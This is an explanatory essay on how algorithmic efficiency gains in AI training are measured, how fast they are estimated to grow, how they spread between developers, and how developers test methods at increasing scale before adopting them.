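# How fast algorithmic efficiency gains spread in AI development, and what slows their adoption

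## What is an algorithmic efficiency gain, and what does it mean for one to spread?

An algorithmic efficiency gain is a change in how developers train an AI model that lets them reach the same performance with less computation. These gains are one of the main sources of progress in AI, along with bigger budgets and better chips. They also make earlier results cheaper to reproduce, so smaller companies tend to become able to afford what only the richest could before.

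After a researcher has an idea for a more efficient method, someone has to check that it works, build it into the training software and train a model with it. Competitors have to learn of the method or discover it themselves. How long these steps take is an open question, and forecasts of AI progress depend on the answer.

### Training runs and compute

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It is trained on a large cluster of chips, using text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each next token, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to make similar errors less likely. Researchers call the average error the loss. The first and largest stage of training, pretraining, uses a broad mass of text. Later stages, called post-training, shape the model's behaviour and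 reasoning.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation for training compute, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 FLOP.

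The dollar cost of training a model to a given level of performance depends on both hardware and algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes hardware as turning dollars into FLOP and algorithms as turning FLOP into performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper chips and better methods both contributed to that fall, but only the better methods count as an algorithmic efficiency gain.

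### How a change of method saves compute

Developers can save compute by changing the architecture, the plan by which a model combines information. Until about 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. The Transformer, which replaced them, lets each token draw directly on the tokens before it. Developers can also change the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's parameters in response to measured error. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that a small Transformer needed 1.67 times as much compute with an older optimizer, SGD, as with the now common AdamW.

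Other gains come from changing the training recipe, which sets how fast to adjust the parameters, how big to make the model, and how much text to train it on. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule called "Chinchilla" after the model they trained to demonstrate it. Ho and colleagues calculate that switching to this rule cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. A developer could in principle adopt it by changing only the model size and the amount of training text.

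Most single changes save less. Gundlach and colleagues took a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time and measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. A newer activation function (the small formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) reduced compute by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. If the gains multiplied, four of the changes together would have given a factor of 3.55, but they gave 1.33, or 2.7 on an alternative reading of the results. So the benefit of a method depends partly on what else is in the model, and a figure one developer reports may not carry over to another developer's set-up.

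Better training data can also save compute. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from data. This matters for how gains spread, because a data set is harder to reconstruct from a published description than an optimizer is.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Such savings are hard to measure by gains in accuracy, since raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is much harder than raising it from 89% to 94%. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, therefore held performance fixed and counted the FLOP needed to reach it. They took the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, and found that by 2019 a newer design reached it with 44 times less compute. This figure depends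 on how long AlexNet was trained. Stopping after 62 passes through the data instead of 90 would have lost almost no accuracy and lowered the factor to 30.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used a measure they called the compute-equivalent gain to compare improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. If a model trained with an improvement at compute C performs as well as one trained without it at compute C′, the gain is C′/C. The measure works for any change of method.

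Gundlach and colleagues turned this single number into a function, because the gain may depend on the size of the run. If the old method reaches some performance with compute C, and the new method needs only C/f(C), then the gain is f(C). With a constant gain of 2, a run of 10^25 FLOP becomes a run of 5×10^24, and a run a thousand times smaller also halves. Now suppose that the gain is 2 at 10^22 FLOP but doubles with every tenfold increase in compute:

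| Old method needs (FLOP) | New method needs, constant gain of 2 | Growing gain f(C) | New method needs, growing gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 5×10^21 | 2 | 5×10^21 |
| 10^23 | 5×10^22 | 4 | 2.5×10^22 |
| 10^24 | 5×10^23 | 8 | 1.25×10^23 |
| 10^25 | 5×10^24 | 16 | 6.25×10^23 |

At 10^22 FLOP nobody could tell the two methods apart. At 10^25 one of them is eight times better than the other.

The growing column is close to a real case, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error, or loss, to its size, data and compute. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for Transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is compute. At equal loss, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's therefore grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so the gain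 grows by a factor of 1.9 for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The measured gain was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, though, so any figure for today's runs is a long extrapolation.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method, so it combines hardware and method in one number. A run of 10^25 FLOP with a gain of 2 has an effective compute of 2×10^25 FLOP, which is what the reference method would need to get the same result. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Raw compute accounted for a factor of 300,000, and better algorithms accounted for the remaining factor of 25.

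Measured efficiency growth can depend heavily on which model is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which switches on only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of these same models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, because their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

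### From idea to use

Suppose a researcher at a large developer notices that rearranging one component seems to make a model learn faster. The researcher first runs a small test, which can take less than a day on a handful of chips. If the result holds up, the developer has to verify it in a series of larger runs, since the gain may shrink or grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even harm small models and still help large ones, in which case developers would reject it after the usual small test.

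Engineers then integrate the method into the training software so that it works across thousands of chips without leaving them idle. Changing the architecture of a half-trained model is rarely practical, so an architectural improvement that arrives a week after a large run begins may have to wait for the next one. After the run that uses the method ends, the developer still has to finish post-training and safety checks before release. Other developers can start copying the method much earlier. If the researcher publishes after the small test, a competitor may well train with the method before the researcher's own employer does.

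A modern model uses many techniques that its developer did not invent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and credits DeepSeek with five of them. The borrowed share may be larger than 12 of 17, because developers tend to cite their own work more readily than other people's.

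### Three meanings of diffusion

Economists call the spread of a technology diffusion, and for training methods the word can mean three things. A method can spread within one developer, from the team that found it to the company's largest run and its other models. It can spread between developers. Or its benefits can spread into the wider economy, as firms and households adopt the AI systems that developers build with it. How fast better training methods spread is mainly a question about the first two. Historians of technology usually study the third, which can happen at a very different speed from the others.

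*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute and test scores of 809 language models. Progress common to all developers raised effective compute 7.5 times over roughly two years. Some developers also got up to 61 times more out of their compute than small developers did. Within a single company, after allowing for release date, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Not all of these differences come from methods failing to spread, since some models specialise in other tasks and a company's advantage includes its data as well as its algorithms. Still, such a wide gap within one company is a reason not to assume that a method reaches every team as soon as one team has it.

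Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of a gain that spreads between developers. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer achieve higher performance with the compute it has. A large developer can therefore share all its methods and still stay ahead, as long as it has more compute and there is still room to improve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a gain can also stay inside a company because the company keeps it secret, because it needs proprietary data, or because it only suits that company's combination of models and hardware.

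A follower also catches up through its own discoveries, not just by copying the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) separates the two in a model where the leader has stopped advancing. Each month, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount a of the gap, while copying, or diffusion, closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G. The gap therefore shrinks at the rate a + δG, which slows as there is less left to copy. Starting from G₀, the gap closes after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a is the initial ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the follower's own research. If the follower starts six months behind and takes a year to catch up, diffusion supplies 80% of its initial progress. The share is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. These percentages are calculated from the assumed lead and catch-up time, and nobody has observed them directly.

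### Terms from the history of technology

Historians and economists often describe diffusion with an S-shaped curve, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off near a ceiling. In 1957, Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest. These curves show how many users have adopted a technology, but not how much each one uses it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that the S shape disappears when the measure includes intensity of use. A count of AI developers using a new method has the same problem, because a developer that uses it in only one small model counts as a full adopter.

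The adoption lag is the time between a method's first demonstration and its use by a given developer, firm or country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 47 years after invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo included newer digital technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* and estimated an average lag of 41 years, falling from 50 years before 1950 to 15 after 2000.

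A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam, electricity and computers are the standard examples. Users usually have to change their products, skills and organisation before they benefit from such a technology. Economists call this work co-invention, and the slow electrification of factories is the best-known case. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, stress that the timing of adoption depends on what the technology offers as well as on the cost of co-invention.

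AI as a whole may well be a general-purpose technology, but a better way of training a model is a narrower improvement, made within an industry that already has the chips, the software and people who know how to use them. It is also largely code, which costs almost nothing to copy. It may therefore avoid some of the delays that slowed physical technologies, since nobody has to rebuild a factory to change an optimizer. Adoption can still be slow, because a competitor may not have the code, or may have it but lack the compute to test it at full scale.

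## How fast do training methods become more efficient?

By most estimates, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls several-fold each year. The estimates range from less than 2 times a year to about 60 times, partly because researchers measure different things as algorithmic progress. Some include gains from better data, which others try to exclude. They also differ in whether they measure how little compute a follower needs to match an old result or how much algorithmic improvements raise the performance of the best models.

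### Tracking the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score

Researchers can measure efficiency gains by picking a level of performance and tracking the least compute used to train a model to that level over the years. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The method needs no theory of how compute turns into performance, but its result depends heavily on the performance level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied it at several levels of accuracy. At 60%, slightly below AlexNet's level, the compute required halved every 7.7 months. At 88%, near the best results of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which would mean a roughly 250,000-fold efficiency gain per year. Few models have reached that level, so a single model trained with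 unusually little compute can determine the estimated rate.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied the same approach to language models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten standard tests, or benchmarks. For each of twelve score levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate at which the compute needed fell was 16 times a year, and an average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted more was about 60 times a year. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year.

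A commenter on the post objected that the result depended on two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Their developers had arguably used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make any later model look like a large improvement. Scher removed both and again got a median of 16, with an average of 44, and the commenter withdrew that claim. Other problems remain. Developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also need more compute each time someone uses them, and a count of training compute doesn't include this.

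### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's figure is a catch-up rate, which measures how fast the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. The rate of progress at the frontier is harder to define. It concerns how much the best models would improve because of better methods if compute grew along a given path. To measure it directly, someone in 2012 would have had to train a model with that year's methods and the compute of a much later year. Researchers instead train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

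Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because a follower can train on the outputs of a stronger model, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Anson Ho discusses in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, kept 97% of the performance of the original model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. The first developer to reach a new level has no stronger model to learn from. A follower also knows that the target is reachable, and may know roughly how the leader reached it. The compute needed to match last year's results could therefore fall 16-fold in a year while better methods improved frontier models much less.

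### Fitting a statistical model

The other common approach uses all the models in a data set, including those that set no record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues took this route in their 2024 study of several hundred language models. They assumed that a model's loss L follows

L = E + A/(q_N·N)^α + B/(q_D·D)^β

N and D are parameters and training data, as before. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and A, B, α and β are constants. The factors q_N and q_D express how efficiently a model uses its parameters and data, and both grow exponentially with the calendar year. The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, and about 22,000 times in total between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study with a similar estimate of 2 to 6 times a year.

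Loss on standard texts is a weak indicator of whether a model can write software or solve mathematical problems. Benchmarks measure these abilities more directly, but models soon score near 100% on them, so no single benchmark can track progress over many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. If many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a statistical fit can estimate both how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is.

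They then assumed that capability equals k·log(F) + b, where F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, a developer could reach the same capability a year later using about a sixth of the compute, because e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

The weak point is k, which Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with only four models in each. The first two generations gave yearly efficiency gains of 5 and 4 times, and the third, Llama 3.1, gave 20 times. A low k means extra compute adds little capability, so methods account for more of the observed improvement in the calculation. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed, and their full range was 1 to 50 times a year. They also assumed the yearly gain is the same at every scale of compute, because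 they had too little data to test this.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic objection. The 2024 formula treats every developer in a given year as equally efficient, but some have better methods than others, and developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If developers with better methods also train on more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to the data and underestimates progress. If they instead feel less need to scale up, the fit overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% in the first case or 93% in the second.

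Whitfill also compared the formula with experiments that hold the method fixed. In those experiments, β, the exponent for data, was about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Since the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β, the fit may have overstated the rate by a factor of about nine. Dividing the growth rate by nine would lengthen an eight-month halving time to six years and shrink the total gain from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold. Whitfill calls the correction a first-pass figure, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons.

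Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, accepts that the objection could be serious. In the Epoch AI essay, he still estimates that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. This is a personal judgement, and it includes post-training, which most estimates capture poorly because developers publish little about the compute they use for it. As a separate check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with about the same compute. The difference in their scores on one benchmark implies a 2- to 5-fold gain per year.

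### How much of the gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which changes make up the 22,000-fold gain. They began with very small models, where they could test changes directly. A modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM of a kind available in 2012. Multiplying the gains from their ablations, which test one component at a time, would have predicted 21.7 times less. They suggest that replacing one part of a modern model with an older version loses extra efficiency because the other parts work best with the modern one.

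They then included rough figures from other research: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76, still about 290 times smaller than 22,000. But the 7.9-fold gain they measured in tiny models is a reason to doubt the strongest reading of Whitfill's correction, which would put the total gain at 3.

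Scale could account for most of the shortfall. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from the LSTM to an early Transformer improves efficiency by a factor of 352, and switching to the Chinchilla rule improves it by another factor of 3.7. All the other changes they counted contribute a factor of 2.6. These factors multiply to a total gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year.

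The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide up factors that multiply. Progress was much slower for developers with little compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected over ten years from Moore's law, the historical trend in chips.

The reconstruction depends on a long extrapolation. As Ho points out, the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the compute at which the large gains appear. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the extrapolation matters by making the difference between the two scaling exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers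 well, and that nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

The total also changed between versions of the paper. It was 6,930 in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICML conference, and more than 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP in an earlier version. The share from scale-dependent changes is steadier, at close to 90% in both the conference abstract and the latest version.

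That share could even be too low. Gundlach and colleagues assigned mixture-of-experts models a constant gain of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20 at 10^20 FLOP, both still growing with compute. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach figures, the same piece calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute actually grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of that slower progress still comes from the single switch to Transformers.

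### Better algorithms or better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that forecasters misleadingly use "algorithmic progress" for any progress that compute does not explain. Developers once trained on barely sorted web pages, but they now filter their text heavily, write synthetic data for the skills they want, and buy more data from specialist suppliers. Ho finds this largely convincing. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, it would have grown a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he doubts that the differences in their design could explain so much.

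Better data explains some estimates better than others, though. The 2024 study measured how well models predict standard texts, and cleaner training data helps little with this unless it resembles those texts. Well-chosen data raises benchmark scores more easily, so the estimates of Scher and of Ho, Denain and colleagues probably include more of its effect. But Ho, Denain and colleagues still found a sixfold gain per year after leaving out models they knew to be distilled, which is one reason Ho is not sure that data accounts for the whole difference.

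For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the oldest text to the newest reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

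Measured together, the newest text and recipe improved on the oldest about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57 times a year. Multiplying the two separate factors would give a 44-fold gain. So here too, separate gains seem to overstate what a developer gets from combining them.

The balance may be different in large models. Patel and Han point out that bad text hurts a small model more, because it has less capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages many times. They add that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and memory use manageable. A method that prevents a run from failing at 10^25 FLOP may save no compute at 10^19.

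Data and algorithms are also hard to separate in post-training. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, needs both a suitable algorithm and a supply of tasks. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which developers train this way, improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with roughly 10 times more compute. Nobody has worked out how much of that gain came from the algorithm and how much from the tasks.

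### Improvements that developers have yet to adopt

All these rates come from finished models, so they exclude any method that developers haven't yet used in one. Progress of 10 times a year could mean that developers adopt new ideas almost at once, or that they are slowly working through a large backlog.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | Cheapest image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 |
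| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8 | Loss of language models, 2012–2023 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | Benchmark scores of the most capable models |
| Scher | 16–60 | Cheapest language models at fixed scores, 2023–2025 |
| Epoch AI essay (Anson Ho) | 10 | Personal estimate that includes post-training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Known changes since the LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 compute |
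| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Public recipes and text, 2019–2025, in small models |

The largest estimates of total efficiency gains are the least useful for judging how much a developer has yet to adopt. A developer that already trains Transformers by the Chinchilla rule has adopted the two changes behind most of the 3,360-fold gain. Based on Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the other changes up to 2023 would make its training at most 2.6 times more efficient, and probably less, since it likely uses some of them already.

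Patel and Han's result is closer to a measure of the backlog, because anyone can use the recipes and text they tested. A developer still using 2019 methods could train about 15 times more efficiently by switching to the public methods of 2025, at least for small models. Few serious developers are that far behind. The figure also leaves out everything companies keep secret, so it doesn't measure how much a well-informed developer would gain from a rival's unpublished methods.

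Scher's catch-up rate shows that at least one developer soon finds a way to match an old result with much less compute. It tracks only the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, so the typical developer may be much slower. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency within a single company, which suggests that the difference can be large. The rate also includes gains from distillation and followers' own discoveries, as well as from copied methods.

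Some methods may bring no gain until someone can afford a large enough training run, even if they are published, understood and free to copy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If A is 10 and T is 4, capability is 16, and raising A to 20 changes nothing. Doubling T to 8 raises capability to 64, because the larger run can use more of what the developer already knows.

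## How do developers find out whether an improvement works at full scale?

The only sure way to measure what a method saves at full scale is to train two full-size models, one with it and one without. The extra model would cost far more than most methods save, so developers test on smaller models and extrapolate. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2025 interview in which Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described this process. He said Google's researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones in medium and then larger experiments, and add a batch of those that still work to the recipe for the final model.

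### Testing at rising sizes

Researchers first train two small models on the same data and with the same compute: a baseline that uses the current recipe and a variant that differs in one component. Ideally they train each several times from different random starting values, because two runs of the same recipe rarely give the same result. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters three times. Its average score on twelve benchmarks ranged from 48.2% to 48.5%, and they concluded that a claimed gain of less than about half a percentage point could be chance.

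Developers need to tune the old method as much as the new one to compare them fairly. Training results depend on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates. A researcher who tries twenty learning rates for the new method and one for the old may credit the new method with a gain that came from tuning.

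The researchers then repeat the comparison with larger models and calculate the compute-equivalent gain at each size. Suppose the gain is 1.5 at 10^20 FLOP, 1.35 at 10^21 and 1.22 at 10^22. The method helped in every test, but its gain fell by about a tenth with each tenfold increase in compute. If that continued, the gain would be about 0.89 at 10^25 FLOP, and the method would make a final run of that size worse.

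Besides measuring loss, the larger tests have to check that training stays stable and that benchmark scores rise. Some methods make large models diverge, meaning the numbers inside the model grow out of control and training fails. Others improve the loss without improving the skills that benchmarks measure.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one. If a developer had to search for the best rate again at every model size, tuning would take more compute than the tests.

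A method called maximal update parametrization, or μP, avoids most of this search. Each artificial neuron adds up signals from the layer before it. If that layer becomes ten times wider, the neuron adds up ten times as many signals, so a training update that shifts all the weights slightly in a coordinated way changes the sum about ten times as much. For the common Adam family of optimizers, μP compensates by dividing the learning rate for those weights by ten. It also rescales the random starting weights and the model's output. As a result, the best base learning rate for a narrow model stays close to the best one for a wide model.

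In 2022, a team from Microsoft and OpenAI used μP to tune a model with 40 million parameters, then used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took 7% as much compute as training the larger model. The basic method covers changes in width, so developers need other rules for changes in depth, batch size or length of training.

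Developers can also find the best settings for several small models and extrapolate the trend to larger ones. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tuned the learning rate and batch size of models with 5 to 108 million parameters, then used fitted curves to choose those settings for models of up to 901 million. At first the smaller batches gave poor results because the researchers had left a third setting, which controls how the AdamW optimizer averages past updates, at its usual value. A researcher who missed this could easily have concluded, wrongly, that small batches don't work.

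### What the tests cost

Suppose a developer trains both the baseline and the variant at 1/1000, 1/300, 1/100, 1/30 and 1/10 of the compute planned for a final run. The ten test runs would use about 30% as much compute as the final run. Stopping at 1/100 would use only about 3%, because the two largest sizes account for nine-tenths of the total.

A method with a gain of 1.2 lets the developer reach the same performance with 1/1.2 of the compute, a saving of about 17%. If the developer uses the method in only one run, the full set of tests costs more than it saves. The result changes if several methods share one baseline, or if the developer uses the method in later runs:

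| Largest test, as a share of the final run | Test cost with own baseline | Test cost per method, ten methods sharing a baseline | Net saving after one run, own baseline | Net saving after three runs, own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 3% | 2% | 14% | 47% |
| 1/30 | 10% | 5% | 7% | 40% |
| 1/10 | 30% | 16% | −13% | 20% |

All figures are percentages of one final run, and the last column assumes three runs of equal size. If the second run is three times as large as the first, it alone saves compute equal to 50% of the first run's, provided the gain still holds.

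The table assumes that the method works, but most methods don't. Suppose the developer tests ten methods at sizes up to 1/100 of the final run's compute, with a shared baseline, then tests the best two at 1/30 and 1/10, and finds one with a gain of 1.2. The tests cost about 56% as much as a final run, so the developer would have to use the method in four runs of that size to recover the cost. Most of the money is spent on the tests at 1/30 and 1/10, even though only two methods get that far.

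Tuning can take more compute than the rest of the testing. Trying five learning rates at every size would raise the compute needed to test one method from 30% to about 148% of a final run. Trying five at the smallest size and using the best one at the larger sizes adds less than 1%.

Developers spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development. Final training runs of released models took a minority of that $5 billion. The rest covers every kind of experiment, so the estimate doesn't show how much OpenAI spent checking efficiency gains. If a developer's experiments used three times the compute of its largest run, that compute would cover about ten full sets of tests, or about a hundred sets that stop at 1/100 scale, with none left for other experiments.

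### Methods that work in one place and fail in another

Researchers have proposed many changes to the Transformer, but developers have adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tried to find out why. They rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in one codebase and compared them with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters. They trained each model on the same web text, then tested it on language understanding, summarising and answering questions. They also trained a separate version of each to translate English into German.

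Most of the changes to the Transformer that Narang and colleagues tested brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped either were small, such as a different activation function, or increased the parameter count or running time. Several of the other helpful changes had been developed in the same codebase the team used, which suggests that a method's benefit may depend on details of the surrounding code.

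The team checked some other explanations. They contacted the inventors of twelve methods, and all six who replied confirmed that the new versions were correct. They also tested 25 configurations of one method, the Universal Transformer. Two improved on its first result, but none matched the ordinary Transformer. They kept the settings fixed for the other methods because they believed a really useful improvement should work without special tuning. A developer that cares only about its own next run may reasonably disagree and tune the method until it works.

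Early results could also mislead. An eighth of the way through training, a method called transparent attention had almost exactly the same loss as the baseline. By the end, its loss was slightly higher. It scored 54 on the language-understanding test, compared with the baseline's 72, though it translated slightly better.

Narang and colleagues showed that gains often fail to carry over to other code and tasks, but they tested models of roughly one size. Zhao and colleagues also tested scale. They compared 19 newer changes with the same baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, then trained the most promising ones, and a few failures, at 3 billion. If all 19 changes were useless, a standard that lets through 5% of useless methods would have about a 62% chance of passing at least one, so they used a stricter standard, which only two changes passed.

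One of the two, HybridNorm, changes how the model rescales its internal signals. When it was then tried at 3 billion parameters, training diverged in all three attempts, each time around step 3,000. A different training recipe might have prevented this, but the smaller model had shown no sign of the problem.

The seven other candidates did better than the baseline at both sizes, but their order changed a lot. The best at 1.2 billion parameters came sixth of the seven at 3 billion. Some of that change is probably noise, since each method had only one run at the larger size. Still, the results suggest that a small test is better at showing whether a method helps than which of several good methods helps most.

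Zhao and colleagues also found that sigmoid attention, which replaces the formula that divides a token's attention among the other tokens, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 percentage points. A developer looking only at the loss might have accepted the small increase in exchange for some other benefit.

### The scaling law that made models too large

The most expensive known error from small tests was about how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule has an exponent of 0.50. Under the first rule, a developer with a thousand times as much compute would train a model 155 times larger on 6 times as much text. Under the second, both would be about 32 times larger.

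Kaplan's team tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but their rule helped set the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, and of several later models. DeepMind tested models of up to 16 billion parameters, and Chinchilla then outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

Two later studies worked out what had gone wrong. Porian and colleagues reproduced the OpenAI result and then changed one part of the procedure at a time, using more than 900 training runs. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before adjusting for batch size:

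| Procedure | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Lowering the learning rate over each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size | 0.50 |

The first correction counts the compute used by the layer that turns the model's internal signals into a prediction of the next token. Leaving it out understates the compute of the larger models by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. The second concerns warmup, the initial period of training when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's team used the same warmup for every model, and it was so long that small models needed extra text to complete it. The team's fixed batch size was also too large for small models, which received only a few hundred updates before reaching their compute limit.

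DeepMind had attributed the discrepancy to the remaining step, lowering the learning rate over the course of each run. This step made little difference, and the final version matched Chinchilla without it.

All three real errors distorted the results of small models more than those of large ones. This changed the slope of the fitted line, and extrapolation magnified the resulting error. Porian and colleagues found that better settings lowered the loss a lot in small models but only slightly in larger ones, so a developer should tune a small baseline carefully. Otherwise, a method that only makes up for bad settings can look excellent in a small test and do almost nothing in the final run.

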